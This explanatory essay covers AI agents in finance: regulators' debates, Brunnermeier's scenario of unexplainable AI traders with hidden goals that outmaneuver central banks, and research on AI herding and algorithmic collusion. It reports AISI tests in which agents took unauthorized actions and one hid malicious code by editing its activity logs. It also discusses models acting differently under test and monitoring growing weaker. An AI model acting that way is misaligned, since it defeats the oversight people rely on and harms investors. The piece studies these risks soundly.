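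Bowman has promoted similar ideas abroad through the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the world's major economies. She chairs its committee on supervision and started its work on good practice for AI. The resulting draft report uses case studies to show how financial firms control AI and recommends a lighter touch for lower-risk uses. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (Bowman, 2026), she asked for comments on where the practices were too prescriptive and where they failed to deal with serious risks.

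The US Treasury helped produce that report. In April 2026, according to Bowman, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair, also called in the largest banks to discuss what Mythos meant for cybersecurity. Such a meeting can happen within days, while a new rule usually takes months. But banks are free to ignore what they hear at a meeting, and this one included only the largest banks.

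Lisa Cook, another Fed governor, is also enthusiastic about adoption. In a speech at an event held by Stanford's economic policy institute, she said she had urged the Fed to study and adopt AI since joining the Board in 2022, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *THE OPPORTUNITIES AND RISKS AI PRESENTS FOR THE ECONOMY AND FINANCIAL SYSTEM*. She also spoke of keeping important risks in mind. Her position is compatible with either colleague's, since Barr also wants central banks to adopt AI faster.

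The clearest opposition to Bowman's approach has come from outside the Fed. In September 2026, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), they wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

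### Before the harm or after it

Bowman and Barr both want banks to use AI with some safeguards, but they differ mainly on when supervisors should insist on those safeguards. Barr wants protections such as customer consent in place as AI agents spread, because he doubts that AI in finance can succeed for long without them. Bowman wants regulators to understand the technology and find a gap in the existing rules before they add new ones. Her principle doesn't strictly require waiting for harm, because regulators can find a gap before anyone gets hurt.

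In practice, though, her approach makes early action harder. She has directed Fed supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks, the kind that make banks fail. A new technology rarely poses such a risk at first. A few hundred agents making small transfers pose no danger to a bank. By the time there are a few million and they do pose a danger, customers will be in the habit of using them and software companies will have built products around them.

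The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She warned that those policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI. But when the OCC (2026) announced changes to its enforcement and supervisory standards in August, alongside a joint rule with the FDIC, it said it wanted to focus on the most significant risks and give banks more certainty.

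The better approach depends on how the harm would occur. If agents occasionally pay the wrong person, a bank can count the disputes, refund the customers and tighten its limits the following month. Waiting to write a rule costs some money, but it shows which limits work, and an early rule might have required the wrong ones. A bank run that lasts minutes would leave no time to learn this way.

The incidents Barr described suggest that his and Bowman's positions could converge sooner than their speeches imply. Neither the April guidance nor the OCC's framework covers AI agents that operate in customers' accounts and that banks can't verify, which looks like a gap by Bowman's own test.

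## The case that AI agents call for redesigned markets

Barr and Bowman disagree about when supervisors should insist on safeguards, but both assume that somebody can check what an AI agent is doing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) considered what would happen if nobody could. He wrote the paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual symposium for central bankers, held in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2026. He thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh its dangers. The paper describes a bad scenario worth preparing for, without estimating how likely it is.

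In that scenario, safeguards on individual agents would not be enough. One option is to require a person to approve every large trade, similar to the explicit consent Barr wants for customers' agents. Consent can work for payments because a customer can judge whether she wants to send $3,000 to her landlord. But if a trading program proposed selling $200 million of bonds for reasons nobody at the fund could follow, the manager would be approving the sale blindly, as Brunnermeier pointed out. Her approval would establish who was responsible for the trade, but it would not give anyone control over it.

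AI agents that behave well individually can also produce bad results as a group, as researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) warned. Brunnermeier's main remedies would therefore change the markets and rules around the agents.

### Asymmetric understanding

Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one side of a deal knows something the other doesn't. The seller of a used car may know that its gearbox is failing when the buyer doesn't, though the buyer would understand at once if a mechanic told them. Much of finance exists to close such gaps. For example, auditors check companies' accounts so that investors don't have to.

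Brunnermeier's central idea is asymmetric understanding. AI agents can learn how people think and respond, partly from the vast amount people have written about themselves, while people can't interpret the rules by which the agents decide. More facts wouldn't close this gap, because an engineer could see every number inside a trading program and still not know why it sold an asset.

The paper says a person understands something, for the purpose of a particular question, if learning more about how it works wouldn't change their answer. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about seventy years when a scientist explained its mechanism in 1971. By this definition, they already understood aspirin well enough, because the explanation didn't change how they prescribed it.

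AI traders are harder to understand in this way because they adapt. A record of what a program did last year may not show what it will do after a rule changes. Understanding is asymmetric when the program reliably predicts how people will respond, but people keep mispredicting the program even with their best understanding of it. A faulty program that trades erratically may confuse everyone, but it doesn't create this asymmetry because it can't predict people either.

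Brunnermeier's main example is a game of Go, in which two players place stones on a board to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. The experts had all the information, since they could see the whole board and knew the rules, but they lacked a way of judging positions that made sense of the move.

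The asymmetry disappeared once the commentators had worked out the move's logic. In a market, it might by then be too late to undo the trade. But Go is a favorable example for the argument, because its rules never change and AlphaGo could practise against itself as often as its developers liked. A trading program can't replay a banking crisis thousands of times to see how the central bank would respond.

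### Hidden goals and unreadable prices

An AI system's goals are misaligned when they differ from what its developers intended. Suppose a company trains a trading program to earn high returns for the risk it takes, using data from decades of falling interest rates. Long-term bonds did well then, so, as Brunnermeier explained, the program might learn to hold long-term bonds instead. While rates fall, this produces much the same trades as the intended goal, so tests on the old data wouldn't reveal the difference. When rates rise, the program can lose a lot of money. A 20-year bond paying 3% a year loses about a quarter of its value if market rates go from 3% to 5%.

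If people could read the program's decision rule, they could correct it before rates reversed. A language model's explanation of its trades might not help, because it can be convincing but wrong, as with loan refusals. Tests are less reliable if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. This is why Brunnermeier argues that unexplainable decisions can make misaligned goals undetectable.

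"Undetectable" is too strong for the evidence so far. The paper cites tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. In the worst incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a software project and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute detected this without a full explanation of how the model worked. However, the tests don't show how much escapes detection, because such reports can't include cases that nobody notices.

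Prices raise a different problem, because investors use them to learn what other people know. Suppose traders bid up a company's shares by $2 for every extra $1 million of profit they expect. If the price rises from $50 to $56, an outsider who knows this rule can infer that traders expect another $3 million in profit.

If AI agents do most of the trading and nobody can read their rules, the same $6 rise might reflect $3 million of expected profit, $1 million of expected profit and a bet on how other agents will react, or no news about the company at all. The price may still contain the information, but outsiders can't infer it.

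Brunnermeier expects this to make people slower to buy in a crash. An investor who thinks a share is worth $50 may buy it at $40 if she knows the price fell because a fund had to sell in a hurry. If she can't tell why it fell, she may wait, and the price may fall further.

Human traders keep their reasons secret too, so inferring those reasons from prices has always been imprecise. As prices become less informative, investors also gain more from studying companies directly, and their trades put some of the lost information back into prices. The paper notes that relying on market prices alone would become less attractive, but it doesn't work out how much information this would restore.

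### How a central bank loses ground

A central bank uses market prices to learn what investors expect, so if prices became harder to interpret, it would learn less and could become worse at predicting the market. At the same time, AI agents could learn to predict the central bank, because its speeches, minutes and past decisions are available as training data.

Brunnermeier describes the relationship as a game in which each side plans around the other's likely response. He warns of financial dominance, in which a central bank can't raise interest rates to fight inflation because doing so would cause a financial crisis.

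Suppose investment funds own $100 billion of government bonds, bought with $5 billion of their own money and $95 billion of borrowed money. The central bank wants to raise rates, which would cut the bonds' value by 6%. The funds would lose $6 billion, more than the $5 billion they put in, and their lenders could force them to sell. If the central bank fears the resulting crisis more than inflation, it doesn't raise rates. Funds that foresee this can borrow more, which makes raising rates later even harder.

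Funds can set such traps without AI, but according to the paper, AI would make them easier to find and harder to recognise. Agents might arrange many positions that each looked harmless, and the central bank might understand only afterwards why it had no good choice left, much as the Go commentators understood move 37 too late.

But a central bank can see some dangers without understanding the strategy behind them. The Fed already tracks how much hedge funds borrow relative to their own money, which is how it spotted November's record. In the example, $95 billion of debt on $5 billion of the funds' own money is alarming whatever the reason for it. Exposure is harder to spot when it comes from contracts that supervisors don't track.

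### A market where people can still trade

As a first remedy, Brunnermeier proposes splitting trading between a fast venue, where AI would dominate, and a slow one for simple orders. People could keep trading in the slow venue if the fast one failed.

He doubts that existing emergency tools would be enough. Exchanges can halt trading during a crash, but agents might learn to trigger halts to shut out rivals. Authorities could switch off AI trading, but algorithms supply most of the offers to buy and sell, so that might make the crash worse. A human venue would make switching off AI trading safer because essential trades could continue there.

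Byron Gilliam, a former investment banker, compared the idea to the backup trading floor his bank once kept in South London. In the Blockworks newsletter article *AI could make markets unintelligible*, he recalled visiting once a year to check that the old computers still worked. Nobody ever used the floor, which he wrote "must have cost the bank a fortune".

The comparison explains why someone might pay for a market that is usually quiet. But a backup market needs its own buyers, while the bank's backup floor needed only working equipment because the people the bank traded with were elsewhere. If a backup market does little business in normal times, few dealers will be there when everyone wants to sell.

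Splitting the market would also leave fewer buyers and sellers in each venue, even on ordinary days. An investor who wants to sell 10,000 shares might find buyers for only 6,000 at the current price and have to accept less for the rest, while other buyers wait in the other venue. And the slow venue would have to decide who counts as human, which is hard when a person types in an order that a chatbot recommended, because the chatbot may have made the decision.

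### Simpler rules and real randomness

Brunnermeier's second remedy is for central banks to replace finely tuned rules with simple, strict ones. Banks now generally need less of their owners' money to back safer assets, for example. Each distinction between assets gives a bank another chance to make a risky one look safe. A simple, strict rule might instead require $6 of owners' money for every $100 of assets, however risky they are.

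He admits that blunt rules penalise good and bad risks alike and calls them a retreat. Under the $6 rule, a bank would need as much of its owners' money for government bonds as for risky business loans. It might then choose the loans, which pay more.

The case for accepting this cost rests on "max-min" reasoning, which means choosing the policy whose worst result is least bad. Suppose a detailed rule costs the economy $1 billion a year if it works as planned, but $20 billion if traders learn to exploit it. A simple rule costs $4 billion either way. Max-min reasoning favours the simple rule because its worst result is a $4 billion loss rather than a $20 billion one. On average, though, the detailed rule is cheaper unless the chance of exploitation is above about 16%. If exploitation would cost $400 billion, that threshold falls below 1%.

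The choice therefore depends on how bad the worst case could be, and nobody has a good estimate for AI agents. Brunnermeier acknowledges that this kind of reasoning can't be applied directly if the range of possible AI behaviour is unknown. Strict rules also leave supervisors less room to adjust, which Bowman would dislike. *The Future of Banking*, an IESE Business School report whose recommendations the paper cites, called for adaptive regulation instead.

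The third remedy is for central banks to make rescue decisions genuinely random, within limits they announce. Central banks sometimes stay vague about whether they would rescue a failing bank, so that banks can't count on it. Economists call this constructive ambiguity. Brunnermeier expects AI to end it, because agents could infer the likely decision from past rescues. He also sees a danger in complete openness, since a predictable central bank is easier to exploit.

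For example, a central bank could announce that it would lend between $40 billion and $60 billion in an emergency, then choose the exact amount at random. Agents couldn't work out that amount in advance, however much analysis they did. But if a trap would be profitable even with $40 billion in lending, randomizing the amount wouldn't prevent it.

Randomness would also reduce the benefits of clear communication, which has helped to calm markets, as Ann Saphir noted in a Reuters report from the symposium. Investors who are less sure what a central bank will do usually want a higher return for the risk, so borrowing becomes more expensive. A central bank would struggle to defend the policy if a sound bank failed because the draw came out low. Brunnermeier considered separate press conferences for people and machines, but thought this would solve only part of the problem.

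### How opaque current AI is

The University of Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan replied to the paper at the symposium in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*. He asked whether developers could make AI easier to explain and better aligned, which the paper hadn't focused on.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside AI models. Their tools can separate a model's internal activity into "features", which represent concepts, and trace "circuits", which combine features into a calculation. According to Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability*, researchers have found interpretable circuits in current models. Goodfire sells interpretability work, so it has an interest in the optimistic view.

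In *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said one major component of these networks was already fairly tractable, but he expected researchers to need several tools for the rest. In one vision model, Goodfire found a pattern of activity that moved as a wolf in the picture walked.

These results are evidence against treating AI as completely opaque. Brunnermeier doesn't go that far, since he says explainability is a matter of degree, but his scenario requires people to keep misreading agents on important questions. The results don't yet rule that out. A supervisor might find that a model's feature for falling interest rates was active when it bought bonds, but she would still have to show that the feature caused the purchase, for example by suppressing it and rerunning the model. Some popular tools also find plausible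 features in untrained networks, so a recognisable feature isn't proof that the model uses it.

Access to a model matters as much as the technique used to interpret it. A supervisor may be able to demand a bank's model and examine it, but an investor on the other side of a trade sees only the price. Better interpretability could therefore help supervisors detect hidden goals while doing little to help investors interpret prices.

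Evidence from monitoring, which relies mostly on a model's actions and written reasoning, is less encouraging. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) described many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Tools for looking inside models may be improving while actions and written reasoning, which are easier to examine, become worse evidence.

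### Older algorithms and older protections

People have traded alongside algorithms for decades. According to the European Central Bank (ECB), trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading by volume in the United States and other major markets. If so, investors already trade with many programs whose rules they can't read, and prices are still useful enough for companies to raise money.

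That figure doesn't settle whether AI agents are different in kind. A program that splits a large order into small ones can use machine learning without modeling the central bank. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, events were hard to follow in large part because they happened so fast. Investigators can replay a fast crash slowly, but that helps less if they can't interpret the decisions behind the trades. Agents that read policy speeches and plan around them would be a real change, but, as Barr acknowledged, autonomous trading by generative AI is not yet widespread.

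Rajan doubted that the change would be as fundamental as the paper suggests. He argued that people are also complicated and hard to explain, and that both sides of the contest may be people using AI. A central bank could use AI to study the market just as traders use it to study the central bank.

Brunnermeier expects traders to keep their advantage even then. He proposes that companies release no AI model to the public until supervisors have a more capable one. This would take a lot of cooperation from AI companies, and supervisors would be relying on a model whose reasoning they might not understand either.

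A stronger objection is that finance already has protections that don't require understanding why a trade was made. Rajan listed capital, collateral and margins, along with limits on size and borrowing. Suppose a fund buys $100 of shares with $20 of its own money and $80 borrowed from a broker. The broker can get its money back as long as it sells the shares for at least $80. It doesn't need to know why the fund bought them, or whether a person or an AI agent made the choice.

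These protections become more expensive if AI makes prices more erratic. If the shares could fall by 35% before the broker could sell them, the broker would need $35 from the fund. Raising that requirement during a crash could force the fund to sell, so the broker would have to ask for more in calm times. This is still a much smaller change than building a second market.

Rajan suggested that the greatest danger might be AI systems acting alike. As a light test, he asked three chatbots to improve "Mary Had a Little Lamb" and got three quite different verses. The result is weak evidence about trading, since there are far more ways to rewrite a verse than to respond to a falling market.

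Saphir reported that other central bankers at Jackson Hole were more concerned with more immediate problems. Susan Collins, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, said papers setting out "stark alternatives" could help the discussion. Rajan thought policy changes should wait for more experience and debate.

Some of the remedies can be delayed more safely than others. If evidence of AI traps appeared, a central bank could simplify many of its own rules or start choosing amounts at random within months. A human trading venue would take longer because it needs experienced traders, and Brunnermeier expects their skills to fade as markets come to depend on AI. Regulators could start with a small trial in a single market to see whether enough people were willing to trade there.

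## Would AI traders move together or collude?

Barr shares Rajan's worry, raised at Jackson Hole, that AI systems might act alike. In Milan, Barr said that traders who relied on a few AI models with similar training data might react alike to news, EconoTimes reported. A shared flaw or a manipulated input could then disrupt markets more broadly. Barr also warned that self-teaching trading algorithms could collude or manipulate prices.

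Herding and collusion would affect market prices quite differently. Traders who herd all buy or sell at once, so prices can move too far. In the form of collusion that researchers have studied most, programs hold back from trading, so prices move too little.

### How much trading AI does today

Both warnings are mostly about the future, since Barr thought autonomous trading by generative AI was still uncommon. The ECB's figure of 60–70% of share trading includes much simpler machine-learning programs.

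But "autonomous" leaves out a lot of AI's influence. If a fund manager asks a language model which shares to sell and then enters the order herself, a flaw in the model can still affect the trade. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) cites a survey in which the share of US workers using language models rose from 30% at the end of 2024 to 45% by mid-2025. The survey covered all kinds of work, so it doesn't show how many trades such advice influences.

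Systems that trade by themselves exist in research, but many aren't ready for a real market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) rated academic designs for trading agents built on language models and found that none included the controls that market rules require.

### Why correlation matters so much

Herding means many traders buy or sell the same things at the same time because they copy each other or reason alike. Its effect on a market depends on r, the correlation between their orders. An r of 0 means one trader's orders don't help predict another's, and an r of 1 means their orders always move together.

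Suppose N traders each buy or sell a random amount every day. The variance of each trader's orders, a measure of how widely they vary, is s². The variance of all the orders combined is then:

s²[N + N(N − 1)r]

The first N is the number of traders' own variances. N(N − 1) is the number of pairings when each trader is paired with all the others, and every pairing adds r times s². With 100 traders there are 100 variances but 9,900 pairings, so even a low correlation can have a large effect.

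Let s be $1 million, and suppose other investors can absorb net sales of $30 million a day before the price drops sharply. If the combined orders follow a bell curve, the results for 100 traders are:

| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation of total orders | Net sales exceed $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | About once in 740 days |
| 0.05 | $24 million | About once in 9 days |
| 0.1 | $33 million | About once in 5 or 6 days |
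| 0.5 | $71 million | About once in 3 days |

At a correlation of 0, one trader's sales mostly cancel out another's purchases, so having more traders makes the market steadier relative to its size. The standard deviation falls from $100,000 per trader with 100 independent traders to $10,000 per trader with 10,000. At a correlation of 0.5, it stays at about $700,000 per trader however many there are. The same arithmetic applies to depositors withdrawing money from a bank.

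Human traders' orders are correlated too, because traders read the same news and often learned the same methods. AI makes this danger worse only if it raises the correlation. Even a high correlation can be harmless, as when everyone sells shares in a failing company and the price falls to what the shares are worth.

### Do AI agents copy other traders?

People can copy each other for sensible reasons. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which financial analysts decide one after another whether to recommend a stock. Each has a private signal about the stock's quality and can see the earlier recommendations. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time. If the first two analysts get good signals and recommend the stock, the chance that it is good rises to 84.5%. The third gets a bad signal, but that only lowers the chance to 70%, so she recommends it too. Everyone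 after her faces the same calculation, so they all recommend the stock whatever their own signals are. Economists call this an information cascade.

If the stock is bad, there is a 9% chance that the first two signals are both wrong. If the first two analysts instead rely on the same AI model, which is also right 70% of the time, that chance rises to 30%. A common signal makes identical actions more likely, which Wang calls the "echo-herding effect". Wang also describes an opposing "echo-discount effect", in which an analyst who knows that earlier analysts used the same model has reason to count their advice only once.

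In a market, copying also becomes less attractive as purchases push up the price. Hansen and Lee, both economists in the Federal Reserve System, tested language models in a small artificial market of this kind. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and its price started at 50. Each trader saw the price, the earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70% of the time, then chose to buy, sell or do nothing.

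In one version, the price adjusted fully after every trade, so a first purchase raised it from 50 to 70. If the next trader had a bad signal, she should have valued the asset at 50 and sold. Following one's own signal was always the best choice. The AI agents did so in 61% of decisions, and the professionals in 46%. Among the AI agents, Llama 3 followed its signals 98% of the time, while Claude 3.5 did so only 37% of the time, often because it acted on one signal but would have done nothing on the other.

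In another version, the price adjusted more slowly, so copying earlier traders could be profitable. The AI agents still avoided herding and almost always followed their own signals, partly because they ignored useful information in the earlier trades. In an example from Hansen and Lee's (2026) slides for a Bank of Finland conference, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset would be worth 30 given a bad signal, and chose to sell. Had it considered the earlier trades, it would have valued the asset at 83 and bought.

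A trading firm would probably try to correct that mistake. When Hansen and Lee told the agents when copying would pay, their behaviour changed a great deal:

| Decision when the price adjusts slowly | Professionals | AI agents | AI agents told when copying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Copied the majority when it paid | 4% | 0% | 47% |
| Copied the majority when it didn't pay | 2% | 0% | 0% |

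The agents' average expected profit rose from 3.80 to 14.95 lire, the experiment's invented currency. So the finding that AI herds less than people applies to models as supplied, and firms have a strong financial reason to change them. Copying can help prices reflect what traders know, but it can still cause trouble. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argued that whether herding is profitable for those who do it makes no difference to a measure of the worst losses.

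The colours of the signals also affected the agents' decisions. When Hansen and Lee replaced the neutral colours with green for good news and red for bad, the agents followed their signals 99% of the time. With the colours reversed, the figure fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the agents bought on bad news and sold on good. The models had apparently learned the usual meaning of the colours from human writing. Many models learn from similar writing, so they might share flaws like this.

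Liu, who discussed the study at a conference on financial stability, questioned how well it represents real markets. The professionals' results date from before 2009, and in practice people and AI often work together. Liu also suggested that AI companies' trainers might have taught the models not to herd. The most serious problem he raised was that each agent in the experiment received its own private signal, while almost all the information an AI model has about real companies is public.

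### Do AI models reason alike?

Suppose 100 traders use the same model, and it is given a false report that a company is about to go bankrupt. They all sell. Nobody has copied anyone, and by Hansen and Lee's measure each trader has followed her own signal, but the correlation between their orders is close to 1. Hansen and Lee did not study this danger, which is the one Barr described, so their result is weak evidence against it.

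More direct evidence suggests that models do make similar mistakes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes earlier research in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Under the standard formula, N forecasters are equivalent to N/[1 + (N − 1)r] independent ones, where r is the correlation between their errors, so r would be about 0.68 here. At that correlation, even a million forecasters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

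Using models from different suppliers may help less than hoped. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also cited a study in which stock price predictions from eight language models tended to move together. In another study it cited, AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models acted more alike. This similarity is reassuring only if the models converge on the right answer, and the misleading commentary shows how they could converge on a wrong one.

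Traders can also share a model without it being obvious. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) studied AI "managers" that traded through separate accounts. The managers came from four model families but delegated their research to the same small set of models. According to the study's records, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, produced about 85% of the research responses. A regulator who looked only at the managers would have overestimated the group's diversity.

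Similar behaviour can also make a market work better. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market for a single asset, with language models trading alongside "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. In each simulation, all the AI traders used the same family of models. With all three families tested, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as AI traders replaced noise traders. The paper concluded that correlated AI behaviour does not necessarily destabilise a market.

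The AI traders in that simulation had an easy job because they could accurately see the gap between the price and the true value. If the asset was worth $60 and cost $55, they all rightly bought it. If they had all wrongly believed it was worth $40, they would have sold, pushing the price away from its true value just as effectively. The result is good evidence that similar traders can correct random noise, but it is little evidence of what happens when they share a mistake.

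Markets can cope with a surprising amount of random error. In a 1993 experiment, Gode and Sunder showed that traders who bid at random within their budgets could still allocate goods efficiently. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) pointed out that a market that copes with random traders may not cope with correlated ones. Shared mistakes don't cancel out the way random ones tend to.

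Other experiments show that AI traders don't always find the right price. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, placed language models in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post prices until they agree on a trade. Prices approached the competitive level more slowly than with people, or not at all, so the models missed more of the possible gains from trade. The model families also behaved quite differently, so trades would be less correlated if traders used a mix of them. In asset market experiments, *Machine Spirits* (2026) found behaviour so varied that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form.

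None of this shows how AI traders would behave in a real crash, when many of them might have similar limits on losses. Suppose 200 funds use similar models. Half have a stop-loss, an instruction to sell automatically, at $45 a share, and the other half have one at $44. When the price falls to $45, the first half's sales push it down to $43, which triggers the other half's stop-losses. Such correlated exits are a plausible risk, and *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, listed them as one.

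The Bank of England is studying whether AI agents herd, together with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks (信報). Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned in June 2026 that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and that they might need new regulation (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). The Bank has also explored "kill switches" for trading (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). In November, its Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

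### How trading programs could learn to hold back

Algorithmic collusion means that trading or pricing programs learn, without being told to, to hold back from competing. Holding back can be profitable.

Suppose two trading programs have information that an asset is worth $62. The price is $50, and every 100 shares they buy raises it by $1. All their orders in a round go through at the same final price.

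- If they compete, each buys 400 shares. The price rises to $58, and each makes $4 a share, or $1,600.
- If both hold back and buy only 300 shares, the price rises to $56. Each makes $6 a share, or $1,800.
- If one holds back and the other buys 450, the price rises to $57.50. The aggressive program makes $2,025 and the other makes $1,350.

Both programs earn more by holding back together, but each could earn still more by buying more while the other holds back. When both hold back, investors who sell to them get $56 a share instead of $58. That price is further from the true value of $62, so it reflects less of what the programs know.

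In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether programs would learn this by themselves. In a discussion of the same title, Yang (2025) described their set-up as an endlessly repeated version of a standard trading model, in which large orders move the price. The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each action in each situation and updates it according to the profit the action makes. It mostly picks the action with the best score but occasionally tries others.

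The programs kept their profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues found that they could do this either through punishment or through a shared learning error. According to a version of the paper for a law conference, these outcomes can reduce both market liquidity and the information in prices.

In the example, a program can tell that its rival has bought too much when the price reaches $57.50 instead of $56. It then punishes the rival by buying 400 shares a round for a while, which cuts each program's profit to $1,600 a round. The rival gained $225 once but now loses $200 a round compared with holding back, so buying more is unprofitable if the punishment lasts at least two rounds.

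This works only if the price reliably shows what the rival did. When other traders' random orders often move the price by $2, a rise to $57.50 is weak evidence of what the rival did. Dou and colleagues found that the programs punished rivals when there was little of this noise and many other investors traded without regard to information about the asset's value. Those investors keep the price from absorbing the programs' information too quickly, which would leave little profit to protect.

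The learning error can occur without punishment. Suppose the rival still buys 300 shares, but random orders now move the price up or down by $5 with equal chances. A program that buys 450 shares either makes $4,275 or loses $225. If it buys 300, it makes either $3,300 or $300. Buying 450 is better on average, but a program that tries it twice and loses money both times gives it a low score and may never try it again. If the program has good luck, it keeps buying 450 and soon corrects a score that was too high. Scores that are too low therefore tend to last, and aggressive orders are more likely to get them because bad luck costs more on a large order.

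Dou and colleagues call this "over-pruning" because the program cuts off good options too early. If several programs learn in the same flawed way, they all settle on small orders and earn as much as if they had agreed to do so. This can happen even in markets where prices reflect information efficiently and punishment doesn't sustain collusion.

Reinforcement learning can have similar effects elsewhere in markets. In research by Cont and Xiong cited in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), programs acting as market makers, which offer to both buy and sell, settled on a wider gap between the two prices than competition would produce. Using the same AI model could also lead sellers to charge more than the competitive price, according to work by Cao and Hu cited in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026).

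More recent research offers the best support for Barr's warning about manipulation. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes Dou and Goldstein's work on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit "positive-feedback" investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. For example, speculators might push a $50 share to $53, wait for these investors to push it to $56, and then sell to them. Unlike holding back, this strategy would move prices too far.

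Four days before Barr's speech, Jakubowski (2026) reported a similar warning in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

### Would collusion survive in a real market?

Critics argue that much of this collusion comes from slow or poor learning. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) described research in which simple Q-learning programs fell into a "cooperative trap" because they stopped exploring too early. It also described work finding that the way programs learn could produce both high prices and patterns resembling punishment, without one causing the other. An apparent punishment might just be a program relearning after an unexpected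 event.

If so, better learning might remove the problem. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), studies have found that Q-learning programs don't collude if they explore enough, and that collusion can break down when programs move from their training environment to a new market. The paper also reports no evidence that Q-learning was widespread in real pricing.

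The main reply is that programs using newer methods can collude too. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with neural networks, which can generalise from one situation to similar ones instead of learning a separate score for each. These programs learned to collude faster than Q-learning programs did, but only in some runs, and they were setting prices for goods, not trading assets. The result still weakens the claim that collusion is always too slow to matter. The paper also pointed to evidence of algorithmic collusion in real markets, but left open whether those programs had learned in the same way.

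If several firms use programs with the same learning fault, other investors still get worse prices. But competition should eventually correct the fault. In the example, a firm with a better program could buy 450 shares and earn $225 more a round, and rivals whose programs had learned badly wouldn't retaliate. Collusion sustained by punishment would be harder to undermine, because rivals would retaliate and the firm would soon lose what it had gained.

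More traders make punishment harder to sustain. If ten programs in the example share the collusive profit, each buys 60 shares and makes $360. If one buys 330 shares while the others still buy 60, it makes $1,089, about three times as much. With two programs, the gain from buying more was only 12.5%. To deter a program from buying more, the punishment would have to last at least four rounds with ten programs, compared with two rounds with two programs. Collusion is therefore more plausible in a thinly traded bond with a few specialist dealers than in the shares of a large company.

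The experiments show how trading programs can collude in markets built by researchers, but not that programs in real markets do so. Real programs face changing rivals, new regulations and owners who replace them when profits are disappointing. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) studied a more realistic task, in which programs using neural networks buy or sell a large order in stages, and looked for punishment directly rather than inferring it from high profits.

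### Why market-abuse law fits poorly

US competition law generally treats collusion as an agreement between firms. Market manipulation cases usually require proof that a trader meant to deceive others or distort the price, or was at least reckless. Investigators look for messages between traders, or for orders a trader never intended to complete.

In the example, investigators may find no evidence of collusion. Two firms each bought a program and told it to maximise profit, and their staff never spoke to each other. The programs' punishments might appear in their trading records, but buying 400 shares is ordinary. If the programs held back because of a learning error, there would be no punishments to find. No law requires a trader to buy as many shares as it profitably could, and people also keep orders small to avoid moving the price.

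Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" for this reason. He asked how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection is a strong point about law and blame, but it doesn't show that investors are unharmed, since they get the same $56 whether or not the programs agreed to hold back. Knowledge at Wharton reported that Dou and colleagues themselves wrote that AI traders could profit "even without explicit coordination that violates antitrust regulations".

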